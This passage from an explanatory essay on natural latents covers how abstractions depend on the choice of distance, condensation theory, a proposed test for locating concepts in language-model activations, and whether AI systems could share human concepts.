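We can also use the theorem to compare natural latents over different divisions of a system. Let Λ be a natural latent over the left and right halves, and Λ′ one over the top and bottom halves. If the left and right halves each reveal Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. If the top and bottom halves each reveal Λ, then Λ′ determines Λ. The two latents are therefore equivalent exactly when each of the four halves reveals both.

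The table fails this test because its top half contains only 50 of the authors and so gives no information about the rest. A gas in a sealed, insulated box passes it. Wentworth and Lorell treat temperature as the natural latent between separate regions of a gas, and average energy as the natural latent between its states at two different times. At equilibrium, a large enough region reveals the average energy, and a snapshot at either time reveals the temperature. Distance in space and distance in time therefore lead to the same abstraction.

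Two sequences of Markov blankets have the same limit if each blanket in either sequence lies inside some larger blanket in the other, as in the clerks' chain. For example, round and square blankets drawn outward from a toaster can meet this condition. Filan's two antennas don't meet it, because blankets drawn along one beam never enclose those drawn along the other.

Different distances also agree when one shared variable dominates. Suppose all the documents come from one newspaper, whose house style adds the same amount, with variance 1, to every score. If the standard deviation of the author and topic effects is only 0.01, the left and right halves share about 5.6 bits about the house style and less than 0.002 bits about all the authors combined. Cutting the table into top and bottom halves, or comparing opposite quarters, then gives practically the same latent. With the original author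 effects, the left and right halves would share more than 200 bits about the authors, and the distances would no longer agree.

Many systems lie between these extremes, with several shared features that fade at different rates. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* reports that, for Gaussian variables, the best approximate latent keeps only features whose correlation is above a certain threshold. As distance grows, a shared concept should therefore lose features one at a time instead of blurring. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and two features have correlations of 0.9ᵏ and 0.6ᵏ at k steps. The second feature drops out at the third step and the first at the twelfth. If two definitions of distance make the features fade in the same order, the cutoffs can differ, but the same feature lasts longer under both. If the orders are opposite, two observers using different definitions may each keep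 the feature that the other has dropped.

### Keeping both answers

*Condensation*, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, doesn't require choosing between authors and topics. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that the theory assigns a separate latent to every group of observations that share something. The table could have one latent for each author's row and one for each topic's column. In a perfect condensation, any single observation is enough to determine all the latents that contribute to it.

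If two observers have perfect condensations of the same observations, then for any group of observations, one observer's latents for that group and all larger groups containing it together determine the other's. The uniqueness of natural latents is the special case in which only one latent is shared and it contributes to every observation.

This makes progress on the problem of distance, because the data determine which groups have something in common. The formality scores are far from a perfect condensation, since a single score gives only 0.29 bits about its author. Whole documents might come closer, because a few pages can reveal both the author's spelling and the topic. The observers still need to start from the same observations, which *Condensation and relevance* compares to the readings of scientific instruments.

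### A test for concepts in a model

The conditions for agreement suggest a way to test a claimed abstraction in an AI system. Suppose researchers claim that a language model has the concept of a medical text. They could look for that concept in the model's activations in three ways: by finding what distant passages of the same document have in common, what documents by different authors have in common, and which activations have similar directions. Each method labels every passage as medical or not.

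The next step is to measure how well each set of labels predicts the others on new passages. If half the passages are medical and two sets of labels agree 95% of the time, they share 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. At 70% agreement they share only 0.12 bits. Shuffling the passages, as Gröger and colleagues did when comparing models, would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

Researchers should measure prediction in both directions, because one abstraction may be a finer version of another. An abstraction that distinguishes cardiology, cancer, law and sport predicts the medical label perfectly, but the medical label can't distinguish cardiology from cancer. In the table, author effects and topic effects don't predict each other at all, so they are separate abstractions.

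Finally, researchers should change the activations and observe the output. If two methods found the same concept, using either method's direction to change it from medical to legal should have similar effects, both on the next sentence and on paragraphs much later. If the effects differ, one method may have found something that merely accompanies medical text, such as the layout of hospital websites.

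Some divisions make the test useless. If the parts are a transformer's layers, the whole prompt is a natural latent, because the prompt determines every layer's activations and, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, those activations almost certainly determine the prompt. By the uniqueness theorem, any other natural latent over the layers is equivalent to the prompt, so the test can't find a more selective concept unless there is noise or the observer is limited.

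Studies that search directly for natural latents in trained language models are hard to find, and the theory's developers are wary of such searches. When a reader of *Natural Latents* asked about uses in AI safety, the developers replied that anyone applying the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions and language.

The closest experiments train a network to separate shared information instead of looking for it afterwards. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes an image compressor with three channels, designed to separate what several vision tasks have in common from what each needs on its own. The parts are tasks, not regions of space or stretches of time. The shared channel could be a useful abstraction for those tasks, but a different set of tasks might produce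 a different one.

### Does dependence on distance undermine the hope?

Wentworth's practical aim was to find human concepts inside AI systems, so that people can tell a system what they care about. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that to follow human values, a system must also direct its own goals at those concepts, not just track what people mean by the words.

One view is that because abstractions depend on distance, we have less hope of finding human concepts in an AI system. Human concepts suit creatures that live for decades and handle objects about the size of their hands. An AI system that processes millions of files a day may have little use for the same distances. Today's models may resemble each other, and us, mainly because people produced their training data at a human scale. Systems that learn from other data could keep different information, just as an observer who compares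 authors keeps different information from one who compares topics.

The opposing view is that a learner's data and tasks narrow the choice enough. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have identified most of the things a word could refer to. They also argue that natural latents are useful to many kinds of learner. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from any single part, which suits a learner that can't rely on any one input.

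*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) gives a more formal reason for optimism. Zheng et al. prove that if the classes in a dataset are diverse enough, a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind them without assuming what type they are. When only some concepts meet the conditions, weaker guarantees still cover as many as possible. But the data have to come in classes. In the table, this would be like knowing which author wrote each document, which already favours some comparisons over others.

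The training method may narrow the choice too. IAIFI describes a mathematical result about deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. Most of the best solutions give different networks different representations, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds solutions whose representations match up to a rotation, even when the networks differ in width, depth and training data. This helps explain why artificial networks might agree with each other, but it is weaker evidence that they will agree with people, whose brains may learn differently.

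The table suggests that the abstractions a learner needs could depend on its tasks. A learner that only has to predict how familiar authors will write about new topics needs just the author effects, which reduce the variance of its errors from 3 to 2. One that only has to predict what new authors will write about familiar topics needs just the topic effects, and one that has to do both needs both. Language models have to predict text by many authors on many topics, over short and long stretches, so they probably keep abstractions that suit many distances, including the ones people use. If so, the fact that abstractions depend on distance is a serious objection to the idea that a model has one correct list of concepts, but a weaker objection to the hope of finding human concepts somewhere in it. A system trained intensively on one narrow task could still lose concepts that the task doesn't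 require.

We may be unable to find some human concepts whichever distance we choose. Another commenter on *Natural Latents* noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, two patients may look the same on every camera in a hospital although only one is in pain. No way of dividing up the footage would then produce a natural latent that distinguishes them.
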